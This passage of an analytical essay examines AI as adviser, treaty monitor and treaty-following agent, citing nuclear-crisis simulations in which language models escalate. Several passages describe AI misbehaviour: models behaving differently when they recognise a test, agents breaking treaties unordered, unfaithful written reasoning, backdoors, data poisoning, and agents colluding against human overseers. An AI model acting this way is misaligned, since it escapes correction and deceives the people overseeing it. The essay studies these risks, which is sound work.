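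An objective adviser should give the same advice on the same facts, whatever the wording or language of the question. Researchers can test whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, do this. The largest such test on nuclear policy is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. The study expanded 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations into 9,514 prompts by changing the state that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

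In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and lowering it would probably make the answers more consistent. But more consistent advice is not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

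The advice also depended on which state the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They also mention a separate evaluation, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. If that result holds more widely, Russia would have grounds to object to such a model as a mediator.

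The language in which a model is prompted or reasons can change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which only the side they advised had nuclear weapons. When that side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of its 30 runs in English and in none of its 30 runs in Japanese. In a further test with English prompts, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

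The game was artificial, since launching was always the winning move and the prompt described the model's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language. Still, two hostile governments could consult the same system about the same crisis, each in its own language, and get different advice.

These models may be free of fear in that they have no career or family to lose. But their advice changes with irrelevant factors, so they are not yet objective in the way a mediator needs to be.

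### Escalation in simulated crises

Many researchers worry more about consistently over-aggressive advice than about inconsistent advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, the nations chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

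All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), summarising the results, notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on human feedback, a method developers use to make chatbots less harmful.

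A partial replication showed how much the instructions matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, ten times per condition, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent, but giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

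Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model, which is thin evidence, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. Their result also suggests that whoever writes the prompt can largely decide how aggressive or cautious the model's advice is. If generals know that the prompt tells the system to favour de-escalation, they have the same reason to ignore its warnings as A had to ignore the neutral mediator.

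None of these results shows whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in separate games about a US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

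At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side threatened or launched a nuclear strike, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. At most, a model returned its forces to their positions before the crisis.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. With one, it won 75 per cent of games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, but a government that had tested the model only without deadlines might have thought it safely restrained.

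The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats of all-out nuclear attack gained much less ground until one side had used a tactical weapon. The models did not see the numerical values of their options, but they saw the results of each turn. Some briefings also encouraged attack. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that allies would defect if they backed down. The lack of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about the models than Payne suggests. The rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, though, because in one game GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went further than hinting at nuclear use.

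Three of the games ended in all-out nuclear war, but the LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the models chose that outcome only once. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. The game then ended immediately, so the model could not explain that the attack was unintended. Payne also reports the accidents. It is reasonable to include accidents in a crisis simulation, but these two outcomes do not show that the models preferred total war.

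Prompts and framing therefore drive much of the escalation, but the choice of model also matters. Jensen and colleagues found that adding sentences about an existential threat and a nuclear option significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations in only three of eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The overall rate ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

Nobody can convert these rates into the probability of a real war. Officials can question an AI adviser, consult others and reject its advice, although Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to follow that advice with little thought. A system with its own instructions and secret documents may also behave differently from the public model it is based on. The simulations are more useful as a guide to testing. A government that wants to rely on an AI adviser should test the exact system it will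 use, under deadlines, in different languages and on behalf of different states.

### Agreement among citizens and drafts for diplomats

The best evidence that AI can help people agree comes from discussions among citizens, not between hostile states. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on thousands of people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together.

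The participants had no reason to bluff, since nobody could gain by pretending to be more willing to fight than they were. They also did not have to trust each other to carry out an agreement. The experiment therefore supports using AI to find wording that many people can accept, which is part of a mediator's job, but it did not test the problem Kydd describes.

Ola Mohajer's 2023 column *Штучний інтелект укладе мир* ("Artificial intelligence will make peace") credits AI-assisted online discussions among 1,000 Libyans with helping to create an interim government within four months. Mohajer advocates the technology, and nobody knows how the talks would have gone without it.

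Diplomats have since started to use AI to prepare for negotiations. UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, a summary of a report in The Economist, describes a CSIS simulator for talks on the war in Ukraine. The simulator draws on expert data, media analysis and 374 past peace agreements. Users enter their priorities, and it drafts a deal and estimates how acceptable the main parties would find each term. It is meant to support Western diplomats, so Russia would have reason to doubt its drafts.

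Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian negotiator and envoy of President Vladimir Putin, has a similar use in mind. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* reports him saying that AI could draft diplomatic agreements and then revise them to better reflect Russia's position. He did not say whether he had used it in the talks on Ukraine. Such tools may help each side argue its case and might even speed up a settlement. But each is used on behalf of one party, and neither example shows that AI advice has ended or prevented fighting.

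### Forecasting new wars

An adviser could also warn governments that a war was coming. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for up to three years ahead. Recent violence strongly predicts more violence, so such systems are much better at forecasting where fighting will continue than where it will start. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who searched millions of newspaper articles for earlier signs, call predicting the outbreak of conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem".

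New wars are hard to predict partly because they are rare. Suppose a new war begins in one of every 200 peaceful countries each year, and a system flags 90 per cent of the countries where war is coming and 5 per cent of the others. Over 2,000 country-years there would be ten new wars. The system would catch nine of them but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only one warning in twelve would be right. A forecaster who always predicted peace would be right 99.5 per cent of the time and miss every war. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system can warn of new wars.

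False alarms may be acceptable if the response is to send a diplomat, but not if it is to mobilise an army, because that could start the war the system predicted.

To bring A's and B's estimates closer together, an adviser would need to know who would win a war between them and how much damage each would suffer. Past data are even less help with this, because wars between states are rare, few involved today's weapons, and both governments are trying to hide the facts that matter most about the next one.

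## AI as monitor of agreements

An AI monitor has a narrower job than an AI adviser because it only checks whether states are keeping a particular agreement. Those states may also have consented to the monitoring. The larger the share of breaches it detects, the smaller the penalty a guarantor needs to deter them.

### From declaration to report

Verification usually has five steps:

1. A state declares what it has, such as missiles, reactors or data centres.
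2. Monitors gather evidence. Satellites photograph bases, seismic stations pick up underground explosions, radiation sensors detect nuclear material, and inspectors visit sites. Sales and electricity records help show where computer chips are and how heavily their owners use them.
3. Analysts compare the evidence with the declaration.
4. If the two don't match, the analysts work out who is responsible.
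5. They report to governments, which decide what to do.

AI can add most to the third step. Software can compare each new satellite image of a base with all the earlier ones and flag the few new images that an analyst should look at. It can also help separate a possible weapons test from the tremors that mines and small earthquakes cause every day. This makes it practical to watch thousands of sites, more than any government has enough analysts to cover.

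AI adds less to the other steps. It cannot recover what a sensor never recorded, so a small workshop under an ordinary roof may go unnoticed. It also cannot make a government write an honest declaration, though it may find inconsistencies in a false one.

Attribution is difficult because evidence of a breach often does not show who ordered it. If someone trains a forbidden AI model in a rented data centre, the culprit could be the customer, the owner of the building or the government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving owners and governments a legal duty to report breaches they could reasonably be expected to notice. Failure to report would count as a sign of complicity.

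Some evidence is available only with the consent of the state under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes between methods that need such consent, methods that need little or no access, and methods that depend on rules about hardware. States can withdraw their consent. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Satellites could still count missile silos after that, but not the warheads on each missile.

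### Why a state might refuse inspectors

A state may refuse inspections even if it has no forbidden weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show the inspectors how to attack it.

In one model, State A monitors State B, which could arm in secret. B must be open enough that the risk of being caught deters it from cheating, but not so open that A learns enough to gain more from attacking B, or from an arms race, than from keeping the agreement. If deterring B requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible.

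A simplified example with invented figures shows where agreements become impossible. Suppose B gains 0.3 by arming undetected and loses 0.2 if caught. B no longer gains on average by cheating once A has a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. The agreement is worth 0.52 to A, and war would be worth 0.4 if A had learned nothing from inspections.

Suppose that every ten percentage points of detection also raise A's value from war by 0.015. B can safely open up until A's chance of detection reaches 80 per cent, so any level between 60 and 80 per cent will support an agreement. If every ten points raise A's war value by 0.03 instead, B can safely open up only to 40 per cent, and A would be tempted to attack long before it could be confident that B was complying. With these figures, no agreement is possible once the effect exceeds 0.02 per ten points. The limit would be lower for a more tempting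 weapon, because A would have to watch B more closely.

The problem disappears if A can learn enough from its own satellites and spies, since B then does not have to admit inspectors. It also disappears if inspections reveal nothing of military use to A. In that case, Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because B can safely accept enough inspection that cheating is no longer worthwhile.

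They test the theory on negotiations from three periods:

| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspectors? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Land and air forces, between the world wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Strategic missiles (SALT I), 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Treaty without inspections |
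| Intermediate-range missiles (INF), 1987 | No | Little, after a redesign | Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No deal, then war |

Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

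Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

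The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. That does not mean the trade-off caused all of it, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing to make a deal. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book finds that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. The trade-off is still a convincing explanation of why governments that want a deal so often argue over who may inspect what.

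AI could ease the trade-off by extracting more information from satellite images, so that fewer agreements need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that better sensing is one reason states made more arms control agreements in the later twentieth century. But software that can find forbidden missile launchers can probably find permitted ones too. If B relies on hiding those launchers to survive a first strike, better monitoring from orbit could threaten B as much as an inspector would, and B could not keep the satellites out.

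### An inspector that forgets

Another way around the trade-off is a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to trust such a monitor to report breaches fairly and to keep spies out. A human inspector remembers what he has seen, whereas the operators of an AI system could restrict its output and wipe its memory afterwards.

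*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) uses civilian examples to describe how an AI model could check compliance without revealing confidential information. In one, a regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data, but the company does not want to reveal its code. They agree on a model and the exact question it will answer. The company gives the model its code, and the model can output only "YES" or "NO". Under an arms treaty, a state could give such a model its production records and site plans, and the model could answer only "compliant" or "not compliant".

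Cryptography can answer simple questions about secret information more rigorously than an AI model can. For example, two millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing how much either has, and a mathematical proof backs the secrecy. But someone must first turn the question into an exact calculation, and large calculations soon become impractical. Whether a set of factory records indicates a weapons programme is hard to express as an exact calculation. An AI model can attempt such questions, but its secrecy and accuracy depend on engineering and testing rather than proof.

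Both sides would first have to verify that the machine being used was the one they had agreed on. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it, which the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The parties would also need to check the wording of the question and the limits on inputs and outputs. They would have to look for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a model give a false answer when its input contains a secret signal.

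They would then have to make sure nothing leaked. The chip could use memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Even so, its response time or power use might reveal something about the data. The answers could also give away secrets if A could ask enough questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one location from about a million, so the parties would have to agree in advance on the number of questions as well as their wording.

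An AI inspector's competence needs to be tested separately. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check solutions to 1,000 small puzzles. Each solution gave every point in a network one of three colours, and the model had to say whether any two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time and recognised 14 per cent of the correct solutions. This result is a reason to test an AI inspector, but it doesn't measure what one could do today, because current models are far stronger. The model also did better when it wrote a program to check the answer, which suggests leaving exact calculations to ordinary software.

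Publishing the model would let both sides examine it, but a cheating state could also test records on its own copy until it found some that the model wrongly accepted.

Finally, A would need to know that the records were genuine. One partial solution is a cryptographic commitment, a short code that B computes from its data at the time and hands over. If B later gives the inspector different data, the code will not match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such codes together with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. A commitment shows that B has not changed its records since, but not that they were true or complete to begin with, so someone would still have to look for anything B left out, such as a factory.

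Parts of this technology already exist. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. They used confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial AI, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

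### Four false alarms for every real one

Breaches, like new wars, may be rare. If they are, even an honest and accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, five of them in breach, and an AI monitor flags 95 per cent of the sites in breach and 2 per cent of the compliant ones. On average, it will flag about five sites in breach and about 20 of the 995 compliant ones, so only about one alarm in five will be real.

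If each alarm led automatically to punishment, about four in every five penalties would hit compliant sites.

Automatic punishment would be even less useful against whole states. Suppose a state has 200 of these sites, all compliant. If the monitor's errors are independent, the state has a 98 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in each round of checks. If any alarm triggers a penalty, cheating at one site raises the state's chance of punishment only from 98 to 99.9 per cent. The state has almost no reason to comply, because it is almost certain to be punished either way. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but note that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain.

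A second check would help a great deal if it made different mistakes. Suppose an independent test with the same error rates examined the 25 or so flagged sites. It would confirm about 4.5 real breaches and 0.4 false alarms, so more than nine in ten confirmed alarms would be real. But two AI systems trained on the same images might both mistake the same unusual factory for a weapons plant. For 99 per cent of its alarms to be real without a second check, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 20,000 compliant sites.

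Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Monitors could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer inspection, order a temporary shutdown and, finally, impose a partial penalty. This loses much of the speed that makes an automatic system attractive, but it gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself before it suffers serious harm.

### Checking agreements about AI

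States might want agreements on AI itself, for example to limit dangerous models or pause their development. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides are able to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that AI has no comparable test for detecting harm before it happens. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that has also drafted a treaty against superintelligence, recommends finding out where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Chips are convenient to monitor because they are physical objects and the largest AI projects need thousands of them. But hospitals and armies use the same chips. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dual-use problem across military technologies.

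Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A monitor would have to confirm that developers had described their work accurately, that the work followed the rules, that nobody was secretly using a known data centre for something else, and that there were no hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

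Researchers have proposed six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. States could start using the last three fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods still need substantial research. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the chip security of leading companies, and it may be impossible to repair a flaw in a finished chip. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacement would cost more now because Nvidia has sold many more chips since.

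Harack and colleagues are more willing to give dates. They think that states could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Their estimates for different kinds of agreement are as follows:

| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious work? |
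|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last line is the most discouraging for peace between states, because weapons are what a rival fears most. A drone is mobile and full of military secrets, so inspecting its software creates a severe trade-off between transparency and security.

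The estimate of several months also looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost, time and difficulty of large-scale network traffic monitoring remain uncertain. In his 2026 article, Harack still expected a robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built many of the devices or seriously tried to defeat them.

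Later studies expose other gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites evidence that monitors could detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest facility that monitors could detect. The paper also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published research on monitoring could teach violators how to avoid detection.

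The cost of monitoring may matter more here than it did in older treaties. Coe and Vaynman treat the budget for inspections as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a monitored pause in AI development between the United States and China. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last for almost 32 months, while doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. The payoffs are assumed, but the results suggest that such an agreement is possible only if monitoring is cheap enough.

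### When everyone knows

*How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but does not specify what should happen next. Governments often have reasons to do very little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on a rival's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Governments may also hold back because they fear war or doubt that allies will help.

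Better monitoring would have made no difference when Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles in 1935, because Germany announced the breach itself. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription and an air force. Allied inspectors enforced these terms for several years before leaving in 1927, and Coe and Vaynman found that both Britain and France thought the intrusive supervision had worked. In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested, and the League of Nations condemned the decision in April but imposed no sanctions. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's, far larger than the treaty allowed.

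## AI agents that cannot break a treaty

Monitoring could not restrain Germany in 1935, because the states that knew about the breach chose not to punish it. Another set of proposals would require neither punishment nor an authority above states. Governments are beginning to use AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. If such agents came to do much of a state's military and administrative work, the state could design them to refuse any order that would break a treaty, leaving a later government without the means to cheat.

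AI agents that cannot break a treaty would address the commitment problem from inside the state. In the four-period example, B would keep its promise if its chance of victory were cut to about 0.43. An outside guarantor would need an army to do this, but B's own agents could do it by staying out of the war.

### Roots in Law-Following AI

The idea grew out of Law-Following AI, which Cullen O'Keefe began to develop in 2022 and set out at length with colleagues in 2025. A law-following agent is loyal to the person or body it works for, but it refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

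The case for such agents is strongest in government. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials only weakly, because officials often have legal immunity or can hope for a pardon. States therefore try to prevent abuses through oaths, careful hiring and rules that require several people to agree. Conscience and the fear of prison also restrain officials, but an AI agent that simply does what its government wants may have neither.

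In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply this reasoning to relations between states. They call AI agents "henchmen" if they are loyal to a government and indifferent to law. A human official may balk at breaking a treaty, leak the plan to a newspaper or worry about arrest abroad, but a henchman would do none of these things. They cite experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated tasks to machines, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did.

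A henchman might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell such a breach from one the government had ordered, so even a government that meant to keep its word would have trouble convincing them of that.

### How the agent decides

The treaty that limits a treaty-following agent can be an ordinary agreement between two or more states. But because software can consult very long documents quickly, the text could be far more detailed than usual, with separate rules for individual military bases, answers to foreseeable loopholes, and conditional rules for weapons that do not yet exist. Negotiators would still have to agree on all of it, and a longer text can contain more contradictions.

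Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on treaties about AI itself, though they think the method could extend to cyberwarfare and alliance guarantees. Suppose a treaty bars attacks on power grids, and a general tells an agent to map the weak points in a rival's electricity network. The agent would notice that the order might conflict with the treaty, find the relevant article and consider whether reconnaissance counts as part of an attack. If the article was unclear, the agent could consult other rules of international law or rulings by the treaty's own tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the mapping was to breach the treaty. If that risk exceeded the level the parties had agreed to accept, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

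The agreed level of risk matters a great deal when agents make many decisions. An agent that took 1,000 actions a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of breaching the treaty, would breach it about 50 times a year.

The agent must also treat the treaty as a limit on what it may do, rather than as one consideration to weigh against others. An agent that refused to break the treaty only because sanctions would hurt its government would still be a henchman, because it would cheat when sanctions were unlikely.

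### Who interprets the treaty

By default, agents would follow the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They would also have to consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it, so a state could try to mislead them by planting false evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Agents could instead rely only on records that all the parties had authenticated.

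A harder problem arises when a clause has several reasonable meanings and one favours the agent's own state. Government lawyers often argue for the most favourable reading they can defend, and governments will probably want their agents to do the same. Two honest agents could then apply the same treaty differently. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest having a tribunal of human judges settle such questions. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents had precedents before a crisis. This seems the best available answer, although it depends on both states continuing to accept the tribunal.

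The treaty would also have to cover the agents explicitly. Otherwise an agent might reason that treaties bind only states and that, since it is not a state, it is free to do what the treaty forbids.

### What the other side can check

If state B used treaty-following agents, state A would not need to watch every order B's officials gave. But A would still need to know that the agents followed the treaty and continued to do so. Inspectors could compare the model B was running with the approved version, or measure the electricity use of B's data centres to detect computation missing from the agents' records. B's agents could also connect regularly to a server certified by both states, which would compare samples of the agents' legal decisions with those of an independent system. A trusted AI inspector might do some of this work without revealing B's secrets.

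Comparing the two models shows that B is running the approved one, but not what that model will do in a war. Some AI systems have changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, so an agent could follow the treaty in every inspection and break it later. The reasoning that agents write out before they act is not a reliable guide either. *Treaty-Following AI* reports a set of experiments in which language models correctly described the method for identifying a rule of customary international law and gave plausible answers, but had not used the method.

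### What happens when a state leaves

Most treaties let their members withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice. If B's agents stopped refusing orders once the notice expired, the treaty would bind B only for the length of the notice period. In the four-period example, B would give notice as soon as it was strong, and A would foresee this and attack in the first period. The notice period would have to last until the end of the fourth period to prevent that attack.

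A treaty with no exit raises a different problem, because B owns the computers and could retrain the agents. To make its promise irrevocable, B would have to give up the power to change its own armed forces' software, and few governments would agree to that. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope for commitments that are "nearly irrevocable", but they leave open the question of withdrawal rules, which is probably the most important one for a state in A's position.

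### Doubts from the 2025 workshop

More than forty scholars discussed Law-Following AI at Cambridge in August 2025. The published proceedings record both their interest and their doubts, and do not present a consensus.

Some of the doubts are about legal competence. AI systems have improved quickly at law school exams. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But exams are a limited guide to competence. Experts often disagree about the quality of a legal argument, even briefs from the largest law firms contain errors, and judges sometimes omit from their opinions the reasoning that led to the decision. A model trained on these briefs and opinions may learn how lawyers justify conclusions without learning how they reach them.

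Other doubts would remain even if the agents interpreted the law very well. Someone has to decide whether an agent should follow a rule's literal wording or its purpose, and then accept the results of that choice in every case. People tolerate many laws partly because nobody enforces them perfectly, and states might likewise refuse to sign a treaty that their AI agents would apply to the letter. Some participants worried that placing legal duties on AI systems would draw attention away from the companies that make them.

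The workshop's case study was the law of war. Many states already accept in principle that military AI must comply with it. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, and there is no formula for this. An agent that was too permissive would kill civilians unlawfully, while one that was too strict might refuse to fire on a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers exposed. A ban on crossing a particular border would be much easier to apply, so treaty-following agents look more promising for simple prohibitions than for rules that call for judgement.

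### Program equilibrium

Game theory explains precisely how machines could make a promise binding. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The pairs below give A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

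Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The codes match, so both cooperate and get 3. If B submits any other program, A's program defects, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. B therefore has no reason to change its program.

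Betrayal no longer benefits B, because B can no longer get the payoff of 5. That would require A's program to cooperate while B's defected. But A's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy would cooperate too.

Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing its own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the identical-code program to papers from the 1980s.

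The programs make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are two that carry out a lopsided bargain. Suppose A and B use the same program, in which B always cooperates, A cooperates only half the time, and both defect against any other program. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 if it changed its program, so such programs can bind a state to an unfair deal as firmly as to a fair one.

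The identical-code program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to make the other side defect. The code of two states' agents would differ much more than this.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit is large enough, two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each copy's cooperation depends on proving the other's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer to check a formal version of this theory. They also studied programs with only partial information about their opponent's code, and found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma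 increased as the programs had access to more information about each other.

The paper presents this result as a warning. In its model, cooperation stands for collusion between AI agents against the people who oversee them. If the agents of two hostile states could read each other well enough to keep a treaty, they might also be able to collude against both governments.

### Readable code that is really in control

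The result holds only if the code A reads is the code that decides what B does. Suppose B shows A the agreed program but secretly runs another, and A fails to notice with probability *q*. B gets 5 if A is fooled and 1 if A notices and defects, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is more than the 3 B would get by cooperating if *q* is greater than one half.

A also needs some confidence in what it reads. If it runs the agreed program, it gets 3 when B is honest and 0 when B is cheating. It can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so it should run the program only if it thinks the probability that B is honest is above one-third. In the four-period example, A has to be 90 per cent sure before it gives up its chance to attack.

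The assumption fails for real AI agents in two ways. The code of a modern AI model is mostly an enormous list of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from it how the model will behave in every situation. A state can also act without using the program it submitted, which a player in the game cannot do.

### How a state could get round its own agents

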